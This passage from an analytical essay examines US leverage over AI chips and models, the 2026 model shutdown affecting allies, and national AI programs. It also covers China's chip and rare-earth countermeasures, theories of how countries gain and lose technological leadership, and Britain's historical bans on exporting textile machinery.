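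| Share of spending lost | *e* = 6 | *e* = 3 | *e* = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |

With *e* = 3, a dominant power whose market share falls from 95% to 85% loses more of its threat than one whose share falls from 85% to 50%. The effect is far stronger when substitutes are poor, as in the last column.

Clayton and colleagues use this formula for the price of a basket of foreign inputs, with an elasticity of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. Their full measure of power rises less steeply with the dominant power's share of foreign supply, because it also counts domestic suppliers and how much the input matters to the company. A company might spend 10% of its budget on an input and buy 40% of that input abroad, again with *e* = 3 among the foreign suppliers. Under their other assumptions, losing the dominant power's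 supplies would cost the company about 5% of its profits if that power supplied half of the foreign part, 12% if it supplied 85%, and 17% if it supplied 95%. A fall from 95% to 85% still reduces power about four times as much as a fall from 50% to 40%.

One study uses trade data for 2019 to estimate that finance is an important source of American power and that Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. The United States and its allies often provide more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country buys abroad. The study makes no estimate for AI chips. Its main calculation puts everything except finance into one category, which, as the study notes, could also hide China's control of rare earths.

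Nvidia's share of about 90% would put AI chips on the steep part of the curve. Most countries also have no domestic supplier to turn to, so the simple formula may describe them better than the full measure. If so, a Chinese competitor with only a tenth of a country's chip purchases could considerably weaken Washington's threats. The country wouldn't become equally dependent on China, because a supplier with a tenth of the market has little power. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries can get much of the security they want by slightly diversifying their sources of a few critical inputs.

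That conclusion is too optimistic for chips, at least in the short run. The calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers will sell as much as anyone wants at the old price, which they can't do in a shortage. Inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity also matter. A second supplier without spare chips would be little help, just as the United States was little help in the 1973 oil crisis because it had no spare production capacity.

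### A promise that is hard to break

If overusing power destroys it, a dominant power might do better by limiting itself. In the payment network example, suppose it could bind itself to take at most 20% of each member's benefit. Each member would keep 8, which is more than the 5 it could get alone, so all ten would stay and the dominant power would collect 20 instead of nothing. A limit of 60% would fail, because members would keep only 4.

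Clayton and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strict limit leaves the dominant power better off than complete freedom does. Like Ikenberry, they see international institutions partly as a way for strong states to restrain themselves. But other countries have to believe the dominant power's promise to respect the limit, and it can gain by breaking that promise once they have let their own systems shrink.

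Events since 2025 have made American promises harder to believe. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it never stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected far more people. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. A June 30 Euronews commentary expresses a similar concern in its title, *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026).

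Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that these fears are overblown. He says officials reacted hastily to a reported way around the model's safeguards and used the only tool they had. In his view, a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to itself than by ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital or bank that builds on a model also has to care whether it can lose access, and the June order showed that it can.

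Reiners nevertheless wants Washington to guarantee access, and the European Union has asked it to. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to join Pax Silica, his first request was a guarantee of future access to advanced chips and models. Washington informally assured the Europeans that they wouldn't have to copy American export controls, but it didn't give them the guarantee, so it remained free to cut Europe off.

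Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated guarantees, though they doubt that any assurance can be fully credible. AI presents an added problem because private companies own the technology and have obligations to shareholders and creditors. A statement of good intentions alone would do little, since American rules on AI exports have changed several times in two years. A law would be harder to reverse than an executive order, and a treaty could require notice and compensation.

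Washington might be more convincing still if it promised to suspend a model for allies only when it also suspends it for Americans. It could still act against a dangerous model, but carrying out a threat to cut off allies would hurt Americans too. The June order, by contrast, targeted only foreigners, and Americans lost access as a side effect.

The most credible guarantee of continued access would be physical. The United States made its promise about GPS more believable by buying satellites that couldn't degrade the civilian signal. The equivalent for a closed model would be a copy of its parameters in an allied country's data center, which local staff could keep running after a cutoff. This would protect the ally from American politics, but the copy would be easier to steal, and Washington couldn't switch it off if the model turned out to be dangerous.

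Chips present the same conflict. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches. Members of Congress had already introduced a bill to require location checks in exported AI chips. The checks would make smuggling harder, but they would also give foreign buyers another reason to worry about what Washington might do with their hardware.

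### What national AI programs buy

Allies have built alternatives to an American technology before. After civilians got the full GPS signal, the United States could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that the possibility of losing access was enough to make even allies duplicate a service they could already use for free.

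Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because the cost of keeping up with the best models rises so quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a budget that is large enough today would have to be 8 to 43 times as large in three years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Even so, many governments have started their own programs.

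| Program | Announced scale | Dependence on American technology |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, InvestAI (2025) | €200 billion, mostly private, including a €20 billion fund for very large data centers | Each of these centers needs about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and Europe has no comparable supplier |
| IndiaAI Mission (2024) | About $1.25 billion over five years | More than 38,000 processors by late 2025, mostly American |
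| South Korea (2025) | About $7 billion for AI in the 2026 budget | Nvidia agreed to supply the government and companies with more than 260,000 chips |
| United Arab Emirates (2025) | A campus that could draw 5 gigawatts of power | OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first large data center, with Nvidia chips |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain (2025) | Plans for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years | Nvidia and AMD are the main chip suppliers |

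These sums are small beside American spending. Woodward and Rogoyski cite $285.9 billion in private AI investment in the United States in 2025. India's five-year budget is less than half a percent of that, and the EU's fund for large data centers is under a tenth. The EU and Britain announced more measures after the June shutdown, but Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, asks whether government policy can close a $2 trillion revenue gap.

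The model of Clayton and colleagues suggests that spending reduces a country's dependence if it improves what the country could still do after a cutoff. This is a better test than the size of the budget, because two programs of the same size can have opposite effects on dependence.

Renting a "sovereign" cloud from an American company does the least to reduce dependence. The data stays in the country under local law, but the government doesn't control the underlying technology, and the service may stop if Washington orders the company to end it. Local engineers also learn the company's tools and write software for them, which makes leaving harder. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report that finds this pattern in products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

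A country that buys American chips and installs them at home can keep using them after a ban, so for a few years it is better able to withstand one. But every program its engineers write for Nvidia's software makes Nvidia harder to replace. Buyers also often have to accept conditions to get the chips. In November 2025, Washington authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

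A country that runs open-weight models on its own chips is safe from another shutdown like the one in June. In 2025, Swiss universities went further and trained their own open model, Apertus, though they used a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Most governments would have to rely on Chinese open-weight models for the best performance, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models.

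The most effective spending for reducing dependence on American chips is on other chips and on engineers who can move software between different kinds of chips. South Korea supports its own chip designers, including Rebellions and FuriosaAI, but it is buying from Nvidia on a much larger scale.

These programs look more like insurance against losing access to models than an exit from American hardware, and for a few years they will probably increase foreign demand for American chips. They may still be worthwhile. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that digital sovereignty doesn't have to mean self-sufficiency, which even American companies lack. A country that can keep its hospitals and tax offices running on an older model has much less to fear from a threat to cut off access, even if it could never build the newest one.

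### China refuses the offer

China has gone furthest in reducing its dependence, but American coercion did not start that effort. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included chips in its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, well before the ban on ZTE. The ban then showed how exposed China was. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and survived because Washington agreed to a settlement.

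The effort grew after the American controls of 2022. In May 2024 China launched a third phase of the fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, more than the first two phases combined.

Beijing restricted purchases of American chips even after Washington offered to resume sales, which is more telling. In September 2025, weeks after the Trump administration agreed to let H20 sales resume, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. The model predicts almost exactly this combination of a subsidy for the domestic product and restrictions on a foreign one that may well be better.

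It also counts against Lutnick and Huang's hope that sales would keep China dependent. A government that expects to lose access later has good reason to turn down a bargain. Beijing may also have wanted to protect its own chipmakers, as governments often do even when they face no threat, and both motives lead to the same policy.

### Rare earths

China can also threaten back, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI's supply chain, observes that in such cases a country exercises power through export licenses instead of prices.

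On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for several days in May. Washington responded by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in early July, after Beijing agreed to allow more rare earth exports.

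In October China extended its controls to five more metals and claimed the right to license foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review exports for advanced chips case by case. China was copying the United States, which had long applied its own controls to foreign products that contained American technology.

In the truce that followed, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licenses. In exchange, the United States suspended a new rule that extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on the list. This was the second time in a year that Washington gave up an export control to get minerals. The talks also covered tariffs and other matters, so it's hard to say exactly which concessions were exchanged for which, but it would be hard to argue that the leader in chips held all the power.

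China's rare-earth customers have tried to become less dependent on it, as America's technology customers have. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

Japan had started reducing its dependence on China much earlier. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat captain, the Japanese government helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. With an elasticity of 3, a complete cutoff would then raise costs to 1.6 times their usual level instead of 3.2 times. But this shift took Japan more than a decade, even though rare earths are far easier to produce than advanced chips, and Japan still depended almost entirely on China for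 some of the heavier rare earths.

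## How countries gained and lost technological leads

A threat to withhold a technology works only while other countries can't make something nearly as good. That period can be short. American companies' share of the world market for the main type of memory chip fell from about 70% in 1978 to about 20% in 1986.

Scholars disagree about how countries gain and lose technological leads. One group thinks a country rises by pioneering new industries and declines once others copy them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks how widely a country uses a new technology matters more than who invented it. The two accounts differ on how long an American lead in AI could last and what might end it.

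### Early profits and imitation

The older account builds on the "product cycle" that Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described in 1966. A company in a rich country invents a product and makes it at home, close to its engineers and best customers, because the design is still changing. Buyers have no alternative, so the company can charge high prices. Once the design settles, factories open in other rich countries. Eventually the product is so standardized that low wages matter more than skilled engineers. Production then moves to poorer countries, and the inventor's country may end up importing the product.

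Imitators can eliminate most of a pioneer's profit long before they reduce the number of units it sells. Suppose a machine costs $60 to make and sells for $100, and the pioneer sells a million a year, for a profit of $40 million. Imitators then drive the price down to $70 and take half of a market that has grown to two million machines a year. The pioneer still sells a million machines, but its profit falls to $10 million.

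Robert Gilpin applied this idea to whole countries. Like Krasner, he thought openness helps the leader's competitors learn, in his account through the factories its companies build abroad. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), George Modelski and William Thompson argued that each world power had two bursts of leading sectors, one before the great war that confirmed its leadership and one after. Leading sectors are new, fast-growing industries whose early profits go mainly to the country that pioneered them. Britain had cotton and iron before its victory over Napoleon, and steam power and railroads afterward. The United States had steel, chemicals and electric power before the world wars, and cars, aircraft and electronics after them.

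### Gains from using a technology widely

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concentrates on general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity across most of the economy after a long period of adoption. Electricity is the usual example. Power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and didn't supply half until about 1920. At first, factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and many engineers who knew how to do it.

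Ding gives most weight to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply a technology. Without it, a country with a few brilliant laboratories may invent more technology than it can use.

Wide use of a technology could matter more than a head start. If a country pioneers an industry worth 2% of its economy and the industry triples in size, the economy grows by 4%. If another country gets the same technology years later but uses it to raise output by 10% in industries that make up 80% of its economy, its economy grows by 8%.

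| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gains | Soon after the invention | Often decades later |
| Source of advantage | A near-monopoly on new products | Faster and wider adoption |
| Breadth of growth | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
| Useful institutions | Research laboratories and elite scientists | Broad engineering education |
| How a lead ends | Others copy the products | Another country adopts faster |

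The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favorable review of the book, likens the two accounts to a sprint and a marathon. The accounts often point to the same country, because a country that makes a technology can easily start using it. The most useful cases for comparing them are therefore those in which one country led in the new industries and another led in adoption.

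### Britain, 1780 to 1840

James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny in the 1760s, and Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, another spinning machine, in 1769. Ding finds that productivity and industrial output began to rise dramatically only decades later. The whole economy should have surged sooner if a head start in cotton explained Britain's rise. Estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts fit Ding's timing, though they show a gradual acceleration. Industrial output grew by about 2% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3% from 1801 to 1831.

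Ding argues that Britain overtook France and the Netherlands by mechanizing one industry after another. It had many millwrights, clockmakers and toolmakers who could build and repair iron machines, often without much scientific knowledge. France trained outstanding engineers at the École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, but mainly for state service. British engineers' associations connected their members with scientists and businessmen, and mechanics' institutes offered evening lectures to working people.

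Some of this evidence comes too late to explain how Britain took the lead, since most mechanics' institutes opened after 1823, when Britain was already well ahead. Cotton goods made up nearly half of British exports by the 1830s, so a defender of the leading-sector account could argue that cotton paid for British power even if it did little for average productivity. Ding doesn't claim to explain the whole of Britain's rise. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said he was asking the narrower question of how technology drove that rise, if it did.

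### How the United States overtook Britain

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) cites figures by the economist Angus Maddison. Output per person was 27% higher in Britain than in the United States in 1870 and 35% lower in 1950. Ding studies 1870 to 1914, when Germany was also rising.

By 1913 German companies made more than 80% of the world's synthetic dyes, thanks to university chemists and some of the first large corporate laboratories. But Germany didn't become the most productive economy. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry estimates that German output per worker rose from about 60% of Britain's around 1870 to 76% around 1910, while American output per worker rose from 90% of Britain's to 118%.

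American chemists made fewer great discoveries, but American universities developed chemical engineering as a separate profession, beginning with a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1888. Teachers in the field came to treat oil refining, papermaking and sugar production as combinations of the same steps, such as distilling, filtering and drying. An engineer who had learned those steps in one industry could apply them in another.

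Machine tools, which cut metal to precise shapes, spread in a similar way. New England gunmakers used them to make interchangeable parts, and the tools and the people who understood them then moved into the sewing machine, bicycle and car industries. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which includes a reply by Ding. They find his contrast between Germany and the United States broadly persuasive.

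Broadberry's figures for individual sectors make machine tools a less likely cause of the American lead. American manufacturing was already about twice as productive as British manufacturing in 1870, and the ratio was much the same in 1910. The United States overtook Britain mainly because workers left farms for better-paid work and because services such as railroads and distribution became more productive. This still supports Ding's claim that broad growth matters more than a few new industries. The United States also had abundant coal and iron and a rapidly growing home market, which would have helped it under either account.

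### Japan's lead in memory chips

Memory chips followed Vernon's cycle closely. The American company Intel introduced the first commercially successful dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chip in 1970. In 1976 the Japanese government brought the country's largest electronics companies together in a research program, and within a few years Japanese factories were producing fewer defective chips than American ones. Japan's share of the DRAM market rose from less than 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986, and Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, recalls the fear in Washington that semiconductors and consumer electronics would make Japan the world's leading economic power.

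The American government responded with a trade agreement and a research subsidy. Under the US-Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips abroad for less than they cost to make. In a side letter, it accepted an American expectation that foreign companies would get more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years, about twice their existing share. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan wasn't complying and put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese electronics.

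The 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement helped some foreign rivals of American chipmakers. DRAM prices rose in 1988, so American computer makers paid more and Japanese chipmakers earned larger profits. Higher prices also made it easier for South Korea's Samsung to enter the market, and it was the largest DRAM producer by the early 1990s. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market did reach 20% at the end of 1992.

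The research subsidy went to SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in 1987. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. SEMATECH first planned to develop manufacturing methods but soon concentrated on helping American suppliers of chipmaking equipment. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that its members cut their research spending by about 9%, which suggests that they were duplicating less of one another's work.

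American companies regained the largest share of the whole chip market in 1993 by selling microprocessors, which perform a computer's calculations, and other complex designs. They never recovered their old position in DRAM. This makes it hard to give the agreement or SEMATECH most of the credit, although SEMATECH may have helped the equipment makers that now form part of the American lead.

Japan succeeded in electronics but didn't become the leading economy, which Ding attributes to American businesses' wider use of computers. American universities trained more computer scientists and software engineers, who worked in banks, shops and hospitals as well as in technology companies. Japan made excellent computers but did less to change its service industries by using them. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year in the following decade.

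The leading-sector account is hard to test unless its supporters specify in advance how long a lead has to last. Otherwise, they could dismiss Japan as a counterexample by saying that its lead was too short, because Samsung copied its chips within a decade.

### Objections to Ding's account

David Kang, a scholar of East Asian politics at the University of Southern California and one of the reviewers, thinks Japan had too few people to catch up. He puts its population at about a third of America's, but it was about half, so Japan would have needed to produce twice as much per person to have an economy of the same size. Kang also blames decades of avoided economic reform. Another cause is the collapse of Japanese share and land prices after 1990.

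Ding replies that Japan did come close. In the early 1990s, its economy reached 71% of the size of America's, and its output per person reached about 85% of the American level. But these two figures can't use the same prices, because Japan had about half as many people as America, so 85% of American output per person would have made its economy only about 43% as large. The 71% figure reflects the very strong yen of the time. Ding's comparison with China, which he puts at 65% of the American total, has the same weakness. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy has been larger than America's since the mid-2010s.

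The other reviewers are more concerned about how to apply the theory. Daniel Drezner, of Tufts University, points out that it offers no way to identify a general-purpose technology in advance. He adds that if countries rise and fall because of choices made decades earlier, few politicians will act on the advice. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, want Ding to specify which institutions work before looking at which countries succeeded. Otherwise the argument is circular, because successful adoption is the evidence that a country had the right institutions. They also think he neglects dependence on foreign technology and standards. The Harvard historian Victor Seow asks how governments know that adoption has succeeded, since official figures often make a technology seem better established than it is.

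Ding answers that training widens the base of engineers in every era, even as its form changes from evening lectures to computer science degrees. He also suggests a political reason why governments neglect adoption. A few large beneficiaries will lobby for a chipmaking subsidy, while the benefits of better engineering courses are spread thinly over many industries.

Japan's case is still strong evidence that leading in chips is not enough to make a country the leading economy. It is weaker evidence that slow adoption held Japan back, because so much else went wrong there after 1990.

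### Why a leader may pass up a new technology

Countries that lead in technology have money, skilled workers and early knowledge of new inventions. Brezis and colleagues explain how these countries can still fall behind, even if no one makes a foolish decision.

Their model has two countries, which they call Britain and the United States, with equal numbers of workers and equal productivity in growing food. Productivity in manufacturing rises with experience, but each additional year adds less than the one before, and one country's experience doesn't help the other. Britain starts with much more experience, so it makes all the manufactured goods while the United States grows the food. If people everywhere spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods, British workers get 60% of the world's income and earn one and a half times as much as Americans.

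Then someone invents a better manufacturing technology, which nobody has practiced. The numbers below are an illustration.

| Country and technology | Hourly wage | Units made per hour | Labor cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, old | 15 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Britain, new | 15 | 22 | 0.68 |
| United States, old | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| United States, new | 10 | 22 | 0.45 |

A British company would raise its costs by switching to the new technology, so it keeps the old one. American wages are two thirds of British wages, so an American company can use the new technology to undersell the British as long as that technology starts out more than two thirds as productive as Britain's old one. If the new technology initially produced 18 units an hour instead of 22, the American cost would be 0.56 per unit, and nobody would adopt it.

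After that, the Americans gain more from experience, because Britain has little left to learn about the old technology. American productivity with the new technology rises quickly and eventually passes Britain's. The United States then replaces Britain as the high-wage leader and may, in turn, ignore the next invention.

In the model, even a far-sighted British company has no reason to switch to the new technology early and accept some losses, because what it learns spreads to every other company in the country. It does better to stay with the old technology for as long as that is cheaper. A company that could keep its experience to itself, or a government willing to subsidize early adoption, might decide differently.

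Brezis and colleagues use the Dutch as a historical example. In 1700, Dutch output per person was about 50% higher than Britain's, and merchants in Amsterdam had profitable shipping and banking businesses. Cotton spinning was more attractive to the poorer British, and by 1820 Britain was ahead. *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which leadership can alternate between two countries if knowledge crosses borders efficiently enough. Leapfrogging therefore does not require countries to keep their knowledge at home.

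In 1993 Brezis and colleagues thought Japan might be overtaking the United States. But the United States adopted personal computers and the internet early despite its high wages, probably because both were useful to American businesses almost from the start.

AI fits the model imperfectly for another reason. In the model, both technologies need workers, and the country with lower wages can afford to use the less productive one. But much of AI's value comes from saving labor, which is worth more where wages are high. If a program costs $5 to do an hour's work, it saves money in an office where workers earn $40 an hour but not in one where they earn $4. The model fits AI hardware better. American developers who know Nvidia's chips and software well have little reason to switch to an alternative, while Chinese developers who can't rely on getting Nvidia's chips have a strong reason to.

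### Decentralized governments

In *State structure, technological leadership and the maintenance of hegemony* (2001), Drezner argued that decentralized states are better at innovation, which helps them keep a technological lead. He thought this advantage was larger at the frontier, where a country has to experiment because it can no longer copy what worked elsewhere. If a central government backs the wrong technology, it imposes its mistake on the whole country, and local governments can't correct it.

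Drezner compared two rivalries and concluded that a country needs a decentralized state to stay at the technological frontier. Centralized Britain lost ground to federal Germany in the late nineteenth century, and centralized Japan faltered against the United States in the late twentieth. Two rivalries can't establish that decentralization is necessary. Drezner and Ding also disagree about who won the first one. Drezner chose Germany because he was looking at innovation, while Ding chose the United States because he was looking at productivity.

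Taylor (2007), in *Political Decentralization and Technological Innovation*, tested the claim that political decentralization promotes innovation, using data on about 70 countries from 1975 to 1995. He measured innovation by high-technology exports and by patents and scientific papers, weighted by citations. He measured decentralization in several ways, including federalism and the number of institutions that could block a policy. In almost every test, decentralization made no significant difference. Spain decentralized a great deal, but its relative performance hardly changed. Japan, Israel and Singapore, all fairly centralized, were among the countries that improved most.

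The exception was a group of wealthy countries, which matter most for Drezner's argument. Among them, a 0.1 increase on a 0-to-1 scale of constraints on government was associated with about a third more patent citations per person. That is a large effect, although Taylor calls it fairly small. The result is fragile because it appeared with only one of his measures and in a small sample. His tests covered innovation, not adoption, so they don't show whether decentralized governments are better at providing the kind of engineering education that Ding recommends.

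### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

Taylor suspected that pressure from other countries explained innovation better than the structure of government. Milner and Solstad ask in *Technological Change and the International System* whether such pressure also makes countries adopt technology faster. Companies and workers who would lose from a new technology often persuade their government to block or delay it. A government that feels safe can give in to them. Falling behind is more dangerous in a world of several competing powers, so the government has more reason to overrule those companies and workers.

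Milner and Solstad tested this with data on 20 technologies, including railroads, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They compared how fast each country adopted each technology with how concentrated power was worldwide. Their measure of power combined population, military strength, energy use, and iron and steel production.

Countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among them. At an average concentration of power, the use of a technology per person grew by 4.26% a year. At a concentration one standard deviation lower, a typical-sized change for this measure, it grew by about 5.6%. Over 20 years, the slower rate would multiply use by 2.3 and the faster rate by 3. The link was about a fifth stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. Changes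 in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

Sweden's railroads illustrate the argument. For more than 25 years, its parliament rejected proposals to pay for them, and private attempts failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853, parliament agreed to large public investments, and military security was a major reason. By the early 1870s, railroads were taking almost 15% of government revenue.

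The study has more than 80,000 observations, but they all come from the same 188 years, during which concentration changed slowly and much else changed too. When Milner and Solstad controlled for the spread of democracy, the worldwide link became about a third weaker. In Sweden, the outbreak of a nearby war seems a better explanation than the concentration of power, which had fallen only slightly since 1845.

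If the finding is right, a dominant country's lead partly protects itself, because other countries feel less pressure to overcome domestic resistance to new technology while it is far ahead. Once the lead began to shrink, more of them would hurry to adopt new technology, and it would shrink faster. A dominant power can also create this pressure by frightening its partners, as the United States did when it cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. Milner and Solstad add that competition among several strong countries makes it harder for any of them to stop a technology from spreading, because a buyer refused by one can turn to another.

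### Who makes AI and who uses it

On the leading-sector account, the United States is in a very strong position in AI. Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70 percent, the kind of profit Vernon expected a pioneer to earn. But Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by only three to fourteen months, while Japan took more than a decade to overtake the United States in DRAM. Unless recursive self-improvement keeps imitators from catching up, the early profits from any one model may not last long. Nvidia's chips are much harder to copy, so the American advantage should last longer in hardware than in models.

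Ding expects AI to affect national power mainly through decades of adoption, and he thinks the United States is better prepared for that than China. He made the same case in an interview with The Wire China. As part of his evidence, he counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China for 2020 and 2021. The count is an indirect measure of how many engineers can apply AI, and it predates the chatbots that let people use AI without engineering training.

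More recent figures on use don't clearly favor either country:

- Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which put the United States only 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates led with 64%. The estimate for China was about 16%.
- The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. That was more than a third of the population and about twice as many as six months earlier.
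- About 18% of American businesses used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau.
- China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States installed about 34,000.

The two estimates for China differ by more than a factor of two, which illustrates Seow's concern about measurement. Microsoft bases its estimate on adjusted usage data from its own products, which may miss many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The Chinese government has an interest in high numbers. In August 2025 it set a target of 70% adoption in key areas by 2027.

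None of these figures measures productivity. A student who asks a chatbot for help and a factory that redesigns its production line each count as one user. The factory is more like the electrified factories of the 1920s, and its gains will take longer to appear. China's use of robots suggests it may adopt AI faster in manufacturing. The United States has more software engineers to apply AI in finance, medicine and other services. Services make up a larger part of both economies than manufacturing, which somewhat favors the United States.

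Adoption also affects whether the United States would still find an open order worth supporting, because that depends partly on its share of the world economy. Suppose its share is 25%. If AI raises American output by 10% and output everywhere else by 20%, the American share falls to 23.4%, even if every country uses American models. If AI raises American output by 20% and output elsewhere by 5%, the share rises to 27.6%. These large differences in adoption move the American share by only two or three percentage points.

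## What earlier attempts to keep technology at home achieved

When Japan took over the memory chip market, the United States responded with tariffs and research funding. Governments have also tried to prevent imitation by banning skilled workers, machines or designs from leaving the country. Britain did this with textile machinery, and the United States later did it with atomic weapons, computers and satellites. The bans delayed rivals by a few years to decades, and some hurt the leader's relations with its allies more than they held back its rivals.

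### Britain's bans on emigrants and machines

Parliament banned the export of stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine, in 1696. Over the next century it extended the ban to most other textile machinery and to the people who understood it. From 1750, anyone who recruited a skilled worker for a foreign employer risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. A worker who ignored an official warning to come home could forfeit his property in Britain.

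*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) found that officials at the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement of these laws, were ingenious, but that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Port officers had no reliable way to tell a mechanic from a farm laborer. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill that used Arkwright's spinning machines, sailed for America in 1789 and reproduced the machines in Rhode Island a year later. By 1812 at least 300 British mechanics worked around Philadelphia alone, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, also got his cutlery tools out.

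Machines were harder to hide, so exporters took them apart or gave them false names. One man shipped 500 blades for finishing woolen cloth as "chaff cutters", which farmers used to chop animal feed. If customs officers seized some of the parts, the owner could buy them back for almost nothing, because nobody else wanted them, and then export them. Machine makers estimated that smuggling out the equipment for a whole cotton mill added 25% to its price on average, according to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the record of an 1841 parliamentary debate. They wanted the law repealed, so they had reason to stress how badly it worked.

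That premium worked like a light tax on foreign mills. Opponents of repeal calculated in 1841 that machinery accounted for no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods. On £100 of cloth, a 25% premium on the machinery would therefore add at most £1.25, and a 50% premium at most £2.50. Continental mills' lower wages could easily make up the difference.

The controls on people may have worked better in wartime. The American Economic Association (2017) describes a study by economist Réka Juhász, which found that Britain mostly kept its engineers and skilled workers at home during the Napoleonic Wars. France struggled to catch up even though it sent industrial spies. But the war itself made it hard to move to France, so the law may have contributed little. Keeping the know-how at home did not help Britain much once Napoleon's blockade shut out British yarn. With the market to themselves,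 French spinners learned to compete, and French cotton exports grew for the rest of the century.

Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824. It kept the ban on exporting many machines, but officials increasingly allowed exceptions. Manufacturers could get a license to export the machines that prepared fiber for spinning but not those that spun it, so foreign customers still had to smuggle in the spinning machines or buy them elsewhere. Some exporters thought licenses were granted as favors and hired well-placed friends to get them.

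More and more foreign customers bought their machines outside Britain. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, had started building spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, an unusually good year. When William Gladstone, who ran the Board of Trade, proposed repealing the ban on machinery exports in 1843, he told Parliament about an Italian who had just sent his orders to Belgium because of it. According to Hansard, he also said that workshops in Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery after Britain relaxed its rules, because they couldn't compete with Lancashire. Jensen Huang has made the same argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China.

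An opponent of repealing Britain's ban on machinery exports objected in the House of Lords to giving foreigners an advantage "which we might retain in our own hands", according to Hansard. In the long run, supporters and opponents of repeal were both partly right. After repeal, British companies dominated world exports of textile machinery until the First World War. Their machines also equipped mills in India and Japan, and in 1933 Japan overtook Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth. But that took 90 years, and Britain earned a good deal from machinery in the meantime.

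### Four years of atomic monopoly

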